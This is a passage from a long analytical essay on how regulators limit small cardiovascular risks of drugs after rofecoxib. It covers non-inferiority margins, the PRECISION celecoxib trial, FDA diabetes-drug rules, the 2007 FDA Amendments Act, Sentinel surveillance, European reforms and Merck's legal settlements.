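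The FDA's delay in changing the label is much harder to defend. The VIGOR results appeared on the label 22 months after the agency received them and 14 months after its advisers recommended telling doctors. The trial's publication in November 2000 did not make up for the delay, because the article attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of naproxen, and Merck's representatives were steering conversations away from the subject. The agency could have issued a public statement while it negotiated with Merck. In 2005 it announced a website for new safety information so that the public would no longer have to wait for a label change.

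It is less clear how many heart attacks a faster label would have prevented. At the 2001 rate of sales, Americans filled about 5 million high-dose prescriptions during those 14 months, equal to about 350,000 to 420,000 person-years of treatment. If the drug caused six extra heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, as in VIGOR, the total was roughly 2,100 to 2,500. But if Graham was right that the new label did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose, the same label a year earlier would have prevented few of them. Stopping long-term use of that dose would have prevented more, and VIGOR had already provided grounds for doing so.

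The lack of a trial may have caused more delay than the label did. Detecting a 50 per cent increase in heart attacks from a background rate of 8 per 1,000 would have required about 10,000 patients in each group for a year. If Merck had started such a trial in mid-2001 and needed a year to enrol everyone, it could have had results in the second half of 2003, about a year before APPROVe ended. The trial would probably have compared rofecoxib with other NSAIDs, so a finding of no difference would have been hard to interpret. But a clear excess of heart attacks on rofecoxib would have given the FDA a much stronger case for removing it while other painkillers were available.

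## Numerical limits on small cardiovascular risks after rofecoxib

In 2005 the FDA asked for a long trial of celecoxib, which required deciding how much extra risk the trial had to rule out. No trial can show that two drugs carry exactly the same risk, because every estimate has a confidence interval. Researchers therefore choose a non-inferiority margin, the smallest increase in risk that the trial must rule out. If the margin is 1.3, a drug passes when the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its relative risk is below 1.3.

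### What a margin permits

The smaller the margin, the more heart attacks and strokes a trial has to record before it can give an answer. For two groups of equal size, the total is:

events in both groups = 4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² ÷ (natural logarithm of the margin)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 95 per cent confidence interval, and the 1.282 corresponds to a 90 per cent chance that a drug truly no riskier than its comparator will pass. The numerator is 42.04. For a margin of 1.8, the denominator is 0.3455, so the trial needs 122 events. For a margin of 1.3, the denominator is 0.0688, so the trial needs 611 events. The FDA later chose these two margins for diabetes drugs.

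A drug that does some harm can also pass. With 122 events, the observed relative risk can be as high as 1.26 and the interval will still end below 1.8. With 611 events and a margin of 1.3, it can be as high as 1.11. The same arithmetic gives the approximate chance of passing for drugs with different true risks:

| True relative risk | Chance of passing at 1.8 with 122 events | Chance of passing at 1.3 with 611 events |
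|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 43% | 2.5% |
| 1.43 | 25% | Less than 0.1% |

The last row uses the pooled estimate for rofecoxib from the placebo-controlled trials. A drug like rofecoxib would have about a one-in-four chance of passing the looser test and almost no chance of passing the stricter one. A drug that raises the risk by 30 per cent would nearly always fail the stricter test, so its margin of 1.3 doesn't mean that regulators accept an increase of that size. But a drug that raises the risk by 10 per cent would pass about half the time.

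The meaning of a risk margin also depends on the comparison drug. If an older painkiller raises cardiovascular risk by 20 per cent compared with no treatment, and a new one is 1.3 times as risky as the older one, the new drug raises the risk by 56 per cent compared with no treatment (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). A margin for celecoxib was therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ibuprofen and naproxen affected cardiovascular risk.

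### The 2013 pooled analysis of NSAIDs

The best evidence on that came from the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration, an Oxford University group that collected 639 randomised trials. Bhala, Emberson and colleagues published the results in *Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2013). They had individual patient data from most of the important trials. In the table, "major vascular events" are non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and deaths from vascular disease, and "coronary events" are non-fatal heart attacks and coronary deaths. All figures are relative risks compared with placebo, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

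| Drug and daily dose | Major vascular events | Coronary events | Stomach complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| COX-2 inhibitors, various doses | 1.37 (1.14–1.66) | 1.76 (1.31–2.37) | 1.81 (1.17–2.81) |
| Diclofenac, 150 mg | 1.41 (1.12–1.78) | 1.70 (1.19–2.41) | 1.89 (1.16–3.09) |
| Ibuprofen, 2,400 mg | 1.44 (0.89–2.33) | 2.22 (1.10–4.48) | 3.97 (2.22–7.10) |
| Naproxen, 1,000 mg | 0.93 (0.69–1.27) | 0.84 (0.52–1.35) | 4.22 (2.71–6.56) |

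Compared with placebo, taking a COX-2 inhibitor or diclofenac for a year led to three more major vascular events per 1,000 patients, one of them fatal. For patients whose background rate was 20 events per 1,000 a year, Bhala and colleagues calculated seven or eight extra events per 1,000, two of them fatal.

Few trials had compared the older drugs with placebo, so the analysis used the same indirect calculation as Jenkins and Seligman's 2005 memo. With far more data, the calculation no longer gave an implausible threefold risk for diclofenac. The results supported Jenkins and Seligman's suspicion that some older NSAIDs were as dangerous as the COX-2 inhibitors, but not their decision to presume they were all alike. The FDA acknowledged in a 2014 briefing for its advisers, *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and cardiovascular thrombotic risk*, that naproxen might carry a lower risk than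 the others.

The earlier estimates of American cases assumed that rofecoxib multiplied the heart attack rate by the same factor in healthy and sick patients. Bhala and colleagues found similar relative risks at every level of background risk. This supports the assumption, but they had little power to detect a difference, and only 9 per cent of patients had a history of diseased arteries. They also found that 2 per cent of stomach complications were fatal, far fewer than the one in six that American hospital figures imply. If 2 per cent is closer to the truth, rofecoxib prevented fewer deaths from bleeding than the higher figure suggests.

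Nearly all the events came from trials of COX-2 inhibitors or of high doses of the older drugs, and the average trial lasted less than a year. The results therefore provide little evidence about the risk to someone who takes a low dose of ibuprofen for a headache, or to someone who has taken naproxen for ten years.

### PRECISION

The cardiologist Steven Nissen (2016) led the celecoxib trial, PRECISION, which Pfizer funded. It began enrolling patients in October 2006. Doctors at 926 centres in 13 countries randomly assigned patients with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease to celecoxib, ibuprofen or naproxen, and the analysis included 24,081 patients. All of them also received a drug to reduce stomach acid. The trial had no placebo group because the patients needed daily pain relief and the investigators considered a placebo unethical.

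To pass, celecoxib needed an observed hazard ratio of at most 1.12 for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, with an upper confidence limit below 1.33. It had to meet both conditions in two analyses. The intention-to-treat analysis kept everyone in their assigned group, and the on-treatment analysis counted only events that happened while patients were taking the drug or within 30 days of stopping.

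The investigators planned for 762 events, but patients enrolled more slowly, had fewer events and stopped treatment more often than expected. After consulting the FDA, the investigators reduced the target to 580 events in the intention-to-treat analysis and 420 in the on-treatment analysis, lowered the power from 90 to 80 per cent, and raised the on-treatment limit from 1.33 to 1.40.

The 2013 analysis also raised the question of whether the trial should continue. According to the FDA briefing, Andrew Mosholder, one of the agency's reviewers, concluded that naproxen was safer for the heart than celecoxib or ibuprofen. He asked whether doctors could still ethically assign patients to the other two drugs by chance. The trial continued, and its results did not bear out his concern:

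| Comparison | Hazard ratio, intention-to-treat | Hazard ratio, on-treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib and naproxen | 0.93 (0.76–1.13) | 0.90 (0.71–1.15) |
| Celecoxib and ibuprofen | 0.85 (0.70–1.04) | 0.81 (0.65–1.02) |
| Ibuprofen and naproxen | 1.08 (0.90–1.31) | 1.12 (0.89–1.40) |

Celecoxib passed easily, and would also have passed under the original limit of 1.33. Patients on celecoxib also had about 30 per cent fewer serious stomach events than those on naproxen, counting anaemia from bleeding. Ibuprofen only just passed against naproxen, and would have failed under the original limit. It passed even though 92 patients on ibuprofen had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 66 on naproxen (hazard ratio 1.39, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.91). That difference could be due to chance, given the many comparisons made, but it shows that counting deaths, heart attacks and strokes together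 can hide a difference in one of them.

The main weakness of PRECISION was dropout. Of the patients, 68.8 per cent stopped taking their assigned drug and 27.4 per cent left follow-up. When patients stop taking their drugs, the groups become more alike, which makes a harmful drug look safer and a non-inferiority test easier to pass. On average, patients took their drug for 20 of the 34 months of follow-up, or about 60 per cent of the time. If a drug raised the risk by 55 per cent while patients were taking it and had no effect afterwards, the intention-to-treat analysis would show an increase of only about 33 per cent (0.55 × 0.6), right at the limit.

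The on-treatment analysis avoids this dilution, but the remaining groups would no longer be comparable if patients who felt unwell stopped celecoxib sooner than those who felt unwell on naproxen. Nissen acknowledged that the trial could not rule this out. But the two analyses gave very similar results, and patients left the three groups at similar rates, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result.

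The doses used are a more serious limit on what the trial showed. Regulatory restrictions kept most patients at 200 mg of celecoxib a day, a quarter to a half of the doses that had worried the FDA in 2005. The average naproxen dose was 852 mg, below the 1,000 mg in the pooled analysis, and nearly half the patients were taking aspirin. Bhala and colleagues had warned that naproxen's advantage might disappear at lower doses or in people on aspirin, so the pooled analysis and the trial may both be right. PRECISION supports moderate doses of celecoxib as an alternative to ibuprofen or naproxen, but it had no placebo group and so could not show that any of the three was harmless.

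The FDA's advisers reviewed the PRECISION trial in April 2018, thirteen years after the agency asked for it. They voted 15 to 5, with one abstention, that celecoxib posed no greater risk of heart attack and stroke than the other two drugs, according to Michigan Public's *FDA Panel Affirms Safety Of Painkiller Celebrex*. Many stressed that it still wasn't completely safe. Pink Sheet's *Celebrex PRECISION Trial* reports that the panel wanted more information on why so many patients dropped out.

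### The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs

Concerns about rosiglitazone (Avandia), a drug for type 2 diabetes, led the FDA to set numerical limits on the cardiovascular risk of new diabetes drugs. In 2007 Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski pooled rosiglitazone's trials and reported 43 per cent higher odds of a heart attack. Companies had been winning approval for diabetes drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar, usually in trials of three to six months. But heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, so a drug that controlled their blood sugar could still shorten their lives if it harmed the heart.

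The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) told companies to compare cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes on a new drug with those in a control group. The decision depended on the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk:

| Upper confidence limit | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needs more data, if necessary from a large safety trial, before it applies for approval. |
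| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug if its benefits justify it, but the company must usually run a trial after approval to bring the limit below 1.3. |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further heart trial. |

The two stages let patients get a useful drug before the larger trial was finished, but a drug as harmful as rofecoxib had a reasonable chance of reaching them in the meantime. The FDA reduced that chance by looking at the estimated relative risk as well as the upper limit of its confidence interval. It wrote that a relative risk of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the interval ended below 1.8. It also wanted companies to enrol older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks and are more like the people who would eventually take the drug.

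The FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), explained that none of the completed heart trials had found an increase in heart attacks or similar events, and that some had found a reduction. At a meeting in October 2018, the FDA's advisers had preferred to require trials after approval only when earlier data gave a reason for concern. They also wanted attention to heart problems not caused by blocked arteries, since the old limits did not cover those problems well.

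The clean record gives good reason to expect less harm from the next diabetes drug, but it does not prove that the rule was unnecessary. Companies may have dropped risky drugs because they expected them to fail the required trials. The trials also produced knowledge that nobody would otherwise have paid for. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, notes that the trials led the FDA to approve empagliflozin (Jardiance) and liraglutide (Victoza) for reducing cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes.

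### The same limit for any number of users

The 2008 rule set the same limit regardless of how many people would take a drug. At a background rate of 8 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, a relative risk of 1.3 adds 240 heart attacks in 100,000 person-years of use and 24,000 in 10 million.

Suppose a regulator decided that 240 extra cases was the most it would risk with any drug. For a drug with 10 million person-years of use, the margin would have to fall to 1.003, because 240 is 0.3 per cent of the 80,000 heart attacks expected without any effect of the drug. The table shows what it would take to test this and other margins at 90 per cent power:

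| Margin | Events needed | Person-years of follow-up, both groups | Extra cases at the margin in 100,000 person-years | Extra cases at the margin in 10 million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 15,000 | 640 | 64,000 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 76,000 | 240 | 24,000 |
| 1.15 | 2,152 | 269,000 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 1.003 | 4.7 million | 590 million | 2.4 | 240 |

A trial with a margin of 1.003 would need almost 60 times as much patient follow-up as the drug use it was meant to make safe. If the limit shrank in proportion to the number of users, the required number of events would grow roughly with the square of that number, so no regulator could enforce it. Such a limit would also remove good drugs from the market only because many people needed them.

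But regulators arguably should ask for more precise evidence about widely used drugs. Lowering the margin from 1.3 to 1.15 requires about 3.5 times as many events. For a drug with 100,000 person-years of use, the trial would need more person-years of follow-up than that. For a drug with 10 million, the trial would need less than 3 per cent as many person-years as ordinary use, and it could halve the number of extra cases that the evidence can't rule out. The 2008 rule did not distinguish between drugs by how widely they were used.

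The limit also did not vary with the background rate. PRECISION's investigators expected 20 events per 1,000 patients a year. At that rate, a ratio of 1.3 adds 6 events per 1,000, compared with 2.4 at a background rate of 8.

### How many patients companies must study

Expected use has more influence on how much evidence regulators want before approval. The main international standard is *Population Exposure* (1995), known as E1, which covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It comes from the ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common requirements. E1 recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

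The figure of 100 patients is based on the chance of missing a serious reaction. If 3 per cent of patients had such a reaction within a year, the chance of seeing none among 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Seeing none therefore gives reasonable assurance that the true rate is no higher than 3 per cent. Seeing none among 1,500 patients gives the same assurance that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 500.

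These numbers are of little use for detecting a small increase in heart attacks. If 100 patients took a drug for a year, 500 for six months and 900 for three months, the total would be 575 person-years. At a background rate of 8 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, one would expect about five if the drug had no effect and six if it carried a relative risk of 1.3. Merck's original application for rofecoxib included about 5,000 patients on the drug, more than three times the E1 standard, but they had too few heart attacks to show the risk.

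The ICH's E1 guideline recommends larger studies when a drug might add to an already high background rate of illness or death, or when its benefit is small or reaches only some of the people who take it. A painkiller for elderly people with arthritis could meet the first condition. E1 considers the expected number of users only as a reason for a smaller study: a company may study fewer patients if the drug is for a small population.

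The FDA issued *Premarketing Risk Assessment* in March 2005, between the rofecoxib hearings and its decisions on the NSAIDs. It listed a drug's novelty, the alternatives to it, the patients and their condition, and the length of treatment as factors in deciding how many people to study. The number of expected users was not on the list. The FDA added that larger studies might be appropriate for products given to healthy people, such as vaccines, and for drugs with a safe and effective alternative. Both conditions often apply to products with very large markets, but the reason for larger studies is that each user has less to gain, so a smaller risk is enough to outweigh the benefit.

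In its 2020 draft guidance for diabetes drugs, the FDA expected "substantial patient exposure" because diabetes is common and treatment lasts for years. It therefore asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of data, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart disease or chronic kidney disease.

Those 4,000 patient-years are about seven times as much treatment as in the E1 example, but they provide much less evidence about cardiovascular risk than the 2008 rule required. With a control group of equal size and 20 events per 1,000 person-years, they would give about 160 total events, enough to rule out a relative risk of about 1.7, but not 1.3. At 8 events per 1,000 person-years, they could rule out only a relative risk of about 2.2. The FDA asked for a larger database because many people would take these drugs, but it withdrew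 the requirement that had limited the risk most tightly.

### Diclofenac

European regulators used the new evidence on older NSAIDs to restrict who could take them. In October 2012 the British regulator, the MHRA, told doctors in *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* (2012) that diclofenac carried a heart risk similar to that of the COX-2 inhibitors. It considered naproxen and low-dose ibuprofen the safest of the older drugs. The MHRA also asked for a European review, and the European Medicines Agency announced the result the following June in *PRAC recommends the same cardiovascular precautions for diclofenac* (2013). Doctors were to apply the precautions already in place for COX-2 inhibitors, which meant not prescribing diclofenac tablets, capsules or injections to people with heart disease or a previous stroke.

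Smokers and patients with high blood pressure, high cholesterol or diabetes could still use diclofenac after careful discussion with a doctor or pharmacist, according to Chemist & Druggist's *MHRA warns against diclofenac in patients with cardiovascular issues*. The advice did not cover gels and creams.

Such restrictions can greatly reduce the total harm without changing the acceptable relative risk. Suppose a million people take high-dose diclofenac for a year, and a fifth of them have a background rate of 20 vascular events per 1,000 while the rest have a rate of 5. At a relative risk of 1.41, each group would have about 1,640 extra events. Keeping the drug from the high-risk fifth would therefore prevent half the extra events, provided those patients switched to something safer. In 2005 European regulators barred heart patients from COX-2 inhibitors but not from diclofenac, so some may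 have switched to a drug that was just as dangerous for them.

In January 2015 Britain also ended sales of diclofenac tablets without a prescription. Until then pharmacists could sell a low dose for short-term use. The regulator's advisers thought a doctor should first check whether the drug was suitable, because even short-term use might carry a small risk. That check matters more when many people take a drug unsupervised, since some will have heart disease that they don't mention or don't know about. Low-dose ibuprofen stayed on sale in ordinary shops because regulators judged it safer for each person who took it, so the number of buyers was not the deciding factor.

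## The legal reforms and how well they have worked

A numerical limit on risk is of little use if the regulator can't obtain the trial needed to test a drug against it. When results from the VIGOR trial raised concern about rofecoxib, the FDA had no power to order a heart-safety trial or dictate the drug's label. It also had no national system for searching health records. Two reviews described these and other weaknesses in 2006, and Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act in September 2007.

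### The diagnoses of 2006

GAO examined how the FDA had handled four drugs with safety problems, including Bextra. It found that the agency had no criteria for deciding which safety action to take or when. The Office of Drug Safety, where Graham worked, could only advise the Office of New Drugs and did not always learn what happened to its advice. Its managers kept no systematic record of their staff's recommendations. The safety office had eight directors in ten years, and in 2005 it had 106 staff, compared with 715 in the Office of New Drugs.

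The FDA had also asked for an outside review of its drug safety work. In the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), first released in September 2006, an expert committee blamed a shortage of money, a poorly functioning organisational culture, unclear legal powers and slow communication with the public. The committee said a withdrawal does not prove that the approval was a mistake, because trials in selected patients cannot reveal everything about a drug. It wanted the FDA to keep reassessing drugs after approval and to match its scrutiny to how people would use them, since short trials reveal too little about a drug that many people take for years.

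Both reviews recommended giving the FDA the power to require studies after approval, and Congress did so. The proposals for changing the FDA itself were less successful. The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted the safety office to share authority over safety decisions, but the Act only requires the FDA to consult that office about certain programmes. According to GAO, the FDA began tracking significant safety issues in 2007 but abandoned a draft policy on how to make major safety decisions in 2009. In a report released in January 2016, GAO found that the agency still lacked reliable, accessible data on the safety issues it was tracking.

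### The powers Congress granted

The changes in this table come from the text of the Act, U.S. Congress' *110th Congress Public Law 85*.

| Problem in the rofecoxib case | Change in 2007 |
|---|---|
| The FDA could not order a heart-safety trial. | It can require studies and trials of an approved drug when new safety information appears. |
| Merck and the FDA negotiated the label for six months. | Companies must respond by a deadline, after which the FDA can order the change. |
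| Doctors kept prescribing the high dose for long periods. | The FDA can require a programme that controls how doctors prescribe a drug and pharmacies dispense it. |
| The FDA relied mainly on spontaneous reports. | It must develop active surveillance, with a goal of 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. |
| Journal articles left out heart attacks and deaths. | Companies must post trial results in a public database. |

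The FDA (2013) wrote that label negotiations before the Act were often protracted and that it had few tools for ending them. Now a company has 30 days from the FDA's notice to propose new wording or explain why no change is needed. Discussions can last another 30 days, the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. The process takes up to 90 days, though the FDA can extend the discussions, or shorten the whole timetable in an emergency. Under the draft guidance in FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), the agency's first letter contains proposed wording.

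These deadlines would have cut the rofecoxib negotiation from six months to three. They would not have shortened the roughly 16 months between the FDA's receipt of the VIGOR results and the start of that negotiation, because they run only from the date the agency notifies the company. The Act requires the agency to do this "promptly" but sets no number of days. The label might therefore have changed 19 months after the FDA received the results instead of 22.

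The FDA can also require a study only if it decides that adverse event reports and its own surveillance system will not be enough to answer the question. It can require a clinical trial only if it decides that an observational study will not be enough either. The FDA could have met both conditions for rofecoxib after VIGOR, because observational studies could not reliably detect a modest rise in heart attacks at the usual dose. But an order would not have made people with arthritis more willing to take a placebo for years.

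### Risk programmes and the number of users

The Act lets the FDA require a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy" if a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The company may have to give patients a leaflet or write to doctors. For the most dangerous drugs, the FDA can restrict prescribing to specially certified doctors. After 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, the company must assess whether the strategy is working.

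When the FDA decides whether a new drug needs such a programme, the first factor the law lists is the estimated number of people likely to use it. Other factors include the drug's benefit, the length of treatment and the background rate of the harm. Congress thus made the number of users a legal reason to consider stricter control, but it set no threshold. The test is still whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA may require a programme sooner for a widely used drug, but the law does not require that drug to have a lower risk per patient.

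Restrictions can also keep a drug from people who need it. American Medical News (2006) reported that the American Medical Association objected for this reason to limits on who could prescribe a drug. The Act requires restrictions to be proportionate to the risk and not unduly burdensome, particularly for people who are seriously ill or live far from health care.

Congress set the fines low. A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $250,000 for the first 30 days after a written notice, and the maximum doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million. The total for one proceeding cannot exceed $10 million, which would take about a year to reach. In 2003 Merck sold $10 million of rofecoxib every day and a half. The Act also bars a company from selling a drug while it is violating an order, which is a much greater threat. But the FDA may hesitate to use that power on a drug that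 it thinks does more good than harm, as it did before 2007.

The Institute of Medicine proposed marking new drugs with a special symbol for two years and restricting consumer advertising during that time. Congress instead let the FDA review television advertisements 45 days before broadcast and recommend changes. The agency can require a specific disclosure only if the advertisement would otherwise be misleading. A company could still advertise a drug like rofecoxib to millions of people in its first months on sale.

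### Publishing trial results

The Act requires companies to post the results of most trials of approved drugs within a year of completion, in a database run by the National Institutes of Health. Each entry must include the number of serious adverse events in each group. A reader can then compare the counts without relying on a journal article that the company helped write.

However, the rule has an exception that would have covered VIGOR. A company seeking approval for a new use can delay posting until 30 days after the FDA's decision, but for no more than two years after it claims the exception. VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, and Merck was using the trial to add that disease to the label, so it could have lawfully withheld the heart attack counts from the database until May 2002, a month after they appeared on the label. The rule also applies only to completed trials, so Merck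 would not have had to publish its April 2001 analysis of deaths while the larger Alzheimer's trial was still running.

Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41 per cent of 4,209 trials had met the one-year deadline, and only 64 per cent had posted results at all. The Act allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for violations that continue more than 30 days after a notice, but the government had collected none by then. Even so, outside researchers can now find data on many trials that once would have required a lawsuit to obtain, which is how Ross and his colleagues got the rofecoxib data.

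### How Sentinel works

Sentinel, the surveillance system the FDA built, leaves medical records with the insurers and hospital networks that hold them. Each of these partners converts a copy of its records into a shared format, so that a "heart attack" or a "prescription" has the same code everywhere. To compare two painkillers, analysts write a program that finds people starting each drug, excludes those who have recently had a heart attack, and counts new heart attacks and days of treatment. Each partner runs the program on its own computers and sends back summary counts. The coordinating centre combines the results, usually after comparing the drugs within each partner's data, because patients at one insurer may be older or sicker than those at another.

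The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) reports that the database held 788 million person-years of data from 2000 to 2021, an average of about 36 million people at any one time. It had more than 360 million patient identifiers, though people who changed insurer may have more than one. If such a system had existed when rofecoxib went on sale, it would have recorded about 50,000 person-years of use in the first seven months, close to the 54,000 needed in each group to detect a 20 per cent rise in heart attacks. Partners update most of the data every 3 to 12 months, so the FDA would have had the figures about 10 to 19 months after launch.

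Sentinel can also repeat a comparison as new data arrive, using a sequential test to control false alarms. If analysts test a harmless drug once at the usual 5 per cent level, they have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but if they test the accumulating data ten times, the chance of at least one rises to about 19 per cent. A sequential test can bring this back to 5 per cent by requiring a *p*-value of about 0.01 at each of the ten checks instead of 0.05. This lets the FDA start checking early, though it then needs somewhat stronger evidence of a real harm to trigger an alarm. Sequential testing does not correct for confounding.

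### What Sentinel has found

Between 2016 and 2021 the FDA considered using Sentinel for 330 safety concerns, each a pairing of one product with one possible harm:

| Outcome by the end of 2021 | Concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel could not address the concern | 197 | 60% |
| Assessment still under way | 79 | 24% |
| Assessment complete | 54 | 16% |

The main obstacles were missing clinical detail and the lack of a tested way to identify the harm in insurance claims. Neither would have been a problem for detecting heart attacks in people taking a painkiller, because hospitals code heart attacks fairly reliably and pharmacies record each prescription. But insurance claims rarely show whether a patient smokes or buys aspirin, which makes confounding harder to rule out.

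Some completed assessments led to action. After a Sentinel study of severe uterine bleeding on three anticoagulants, the FDA changed the labels of the whole class. Other assessments were reassuring, but a reassuring result can be wrong. A Sentinel study of health records found no increase in hospital stays for heart failure among patients taking saxagliptin, a diabetes drug. SAVOR, a randomised trial of about 16,500 patients, found a 27 per cent increase (confidence interval 7 to 51 per cent), and in 2016 the FDA added a warning. The trial enrolled patients at higher heart risk, which may explain part of the difference. But regulators needed to detect an increase of about this size for rofecoxib, and the health records did not show it for saxagliptin.

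Sentinel has been much less useful for discovering risks that nobody suspected. In 2019 its analysts gained a tool that scans for many possible harms at once, but none of the 208 analyses they ran from 2018 to 2021 used it. The FDA has since completed three such scans, including one of semaglutide, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*. None produced a new signal, and the alerts matched known side effects. The method therefore seems able to detect real harms, but three drugs are too few to judge how often it would find an unknown one.

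Other countries' experience is similar. The same paper cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9 per cent of the signals came from epidemiological data, and most of the studies that produced these data followed up suspicions that had arisen elsewhere. In a European pilot, researchers reviewed about 500 statistical alerts from British medical records and dismissed more than 400 at the first stage.

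Spontaneous reports therefore remain the main source of new suspicions of harm. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (*BMJ*, 2022) examined the signals that the FDA drew from these reports between 2008 and 2019. According to YubaNet, the FDA had resolved about 70 per cent of 603 signals, and nearly 80 per cent of those led to regulatory action, usually a label change. In a sample of signals from 2014 and 2015, published studies corroborated 30 per cent of the actions, and public Sentinel assessments corroborated none.

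That last figure shows that the FDA still acts mostly on reports. It does not mean that Sentinel contradicted the agency's decisions, since Sentinel may not have studied those drugs. Reports work well for detecting rare and striking harms, whereas with rofecoxib there was already a suspicion to test. Sentinel would have helped, probably by showing a clear excess risk at 50 mg, but people could still have disputed a modest excess at 25 mg.

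### Late studies and fewer staff

The power to require a study does not ensure that the company finishes it on time. Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 on 614 studies that the FDA had required or agreed with companies in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, just over half were complete and a fifth had not started. Companies are also often late with the studies in children that the FDA requires under a separate law. For drugs approved from 2011 to 2023, they completed fewer than 25 per cent of these studies by the original due date and fewer than 60 per cent within ten years, according to *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*. Children are unusually hard to recruit for trials, so delays are probably shorter for adult safety studies.

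Some delays have little to do with whether a company is willing to run a trial. Slow enrolment helped to delay PRECISION, for example, and a legal order could not have changed that. Delay matters a great deal for a popular drug, because millions of people may take it while the trial is running.

The FDA also needs staff to follow up on late studies and interpret signals. In spring 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced cuts of about 3,500 jobs at the agency. The department said it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but reviewers depend on support staff, and the effect on safety work is still hard to measure. In August 2025 the FDA began publishing adverse event reports daily instead of quarterly, so outsiders can now see a cluster of unusual reactions sooner. But the reports still don't show how many people take each drug, so faster publication would have done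 little to reveal rofecoxib's risk.

### The European reforms

The European Union adopted reforms in December 2010, which took effect in July 2012. They created the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which includes experts from every member state and representatives of patients and health professionals. It concentrates on safety, while a separate committee recommends whether to approve new drugs. This partly matches the separation that Graham wanted in the United States, but the safety committee only makes recommendations, and other bodies make the final decision.

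The committee took about eight months to complete the diclofenac review described earlier, while the FDA took 22 months to add the VIGOR results to the rofecoxib label. This comparison makes the Europeans look somewhat better than they should, because they had far better evidence by 2012 than the FDA had in 2000.

European regulators can also require a company to study a drug's safety, either as a condition of approval or later. Since 2013, leaflets for new drugs have carried an inverted black triangle, usually for five years, to encourage patients and doctors to report suspected side effects. The Institute of Medicine's committee had recommended the same kind of symbol, which Britain already used. The symbol may lead to more reports of liver failure or severe rashes, but it is unlikely to reveal a modest rise in heart attacks.

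### The cost of delay

Regulators who demand more evidence can harm patients by keeping a useful drug from them. Americans were complaining about this long before rofecoxib. In 1993 the FDA took a median of 16.3 months to review a priority drug, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress had just allowed the agency to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and by 1995 the median had fallen by half. By 2006 these fees paid for 59 per cent of the drug centre's budget. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought the arrangement put too much emphasis on speed.

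A slower review would not have exposed rofecoxib, because the approval trials had too few heart attacks. Only a larger trial could have done so, and the cost of that trial depends on whether patients have to wait for it. Suppose that 20 new drugs each have 500,000 users. Nineteen of them prevent one more serious event per 1,000 users a year than they cause, and one causes five more than it prevents. A trial that takes two years would identify the harmful drug. Over the first five years, the policies compare as follows:

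| Policy | Events the good drugs would have prevented | Events from the harmful drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large trials | 0 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Trials before approval | 19,000 | 0 | 19,000 |
| Trials after approval, finished in two years | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Trials after approval, unfinished after five years | 0 | 12,500 | 12,500 |

With these numbers, holding every drug back does more harm than having no large trials, and a prompt trial after approval does the least harm. The 2007 Act mostly follows this last approach, which answers much of the objection about delay, but the advantage disappears if the trial runs late. Trials before approval become the better choice if harmful drugs are more common. If four of the 20 were harmful, trials before approval would lead to 16,000 events, compared with 20,000 for prompt trials afterwards. The case for waiting is therefore strongest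 when regulators already have a specific reason to suspect a drug.

### Lawsuits and the criminal plea

Patients' lawsuits cost Merck far more than any fine under the 2007 Act could have. In November 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle tens of thousands of claims, without admitting fault. That is almost two years of rofecoxib sales at the 2003 level, and 485 times the maximum fine for defying an FDA order. In November 2011 Merck also agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour and to pay $950 million in criminal and civil penalties. The crime was promoting rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The civil settlement also covered allegations of misleading statements about heart safety, which were not part of the criminal charge.

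Sums of this size give companies a reason to investigate warning signs early. But the threat is weaker for small risks, even when they cause a great many injuries. An American claimant generally has to show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury. If a drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, the share of users' heart attacks that it caused is:

share caused by the drug = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

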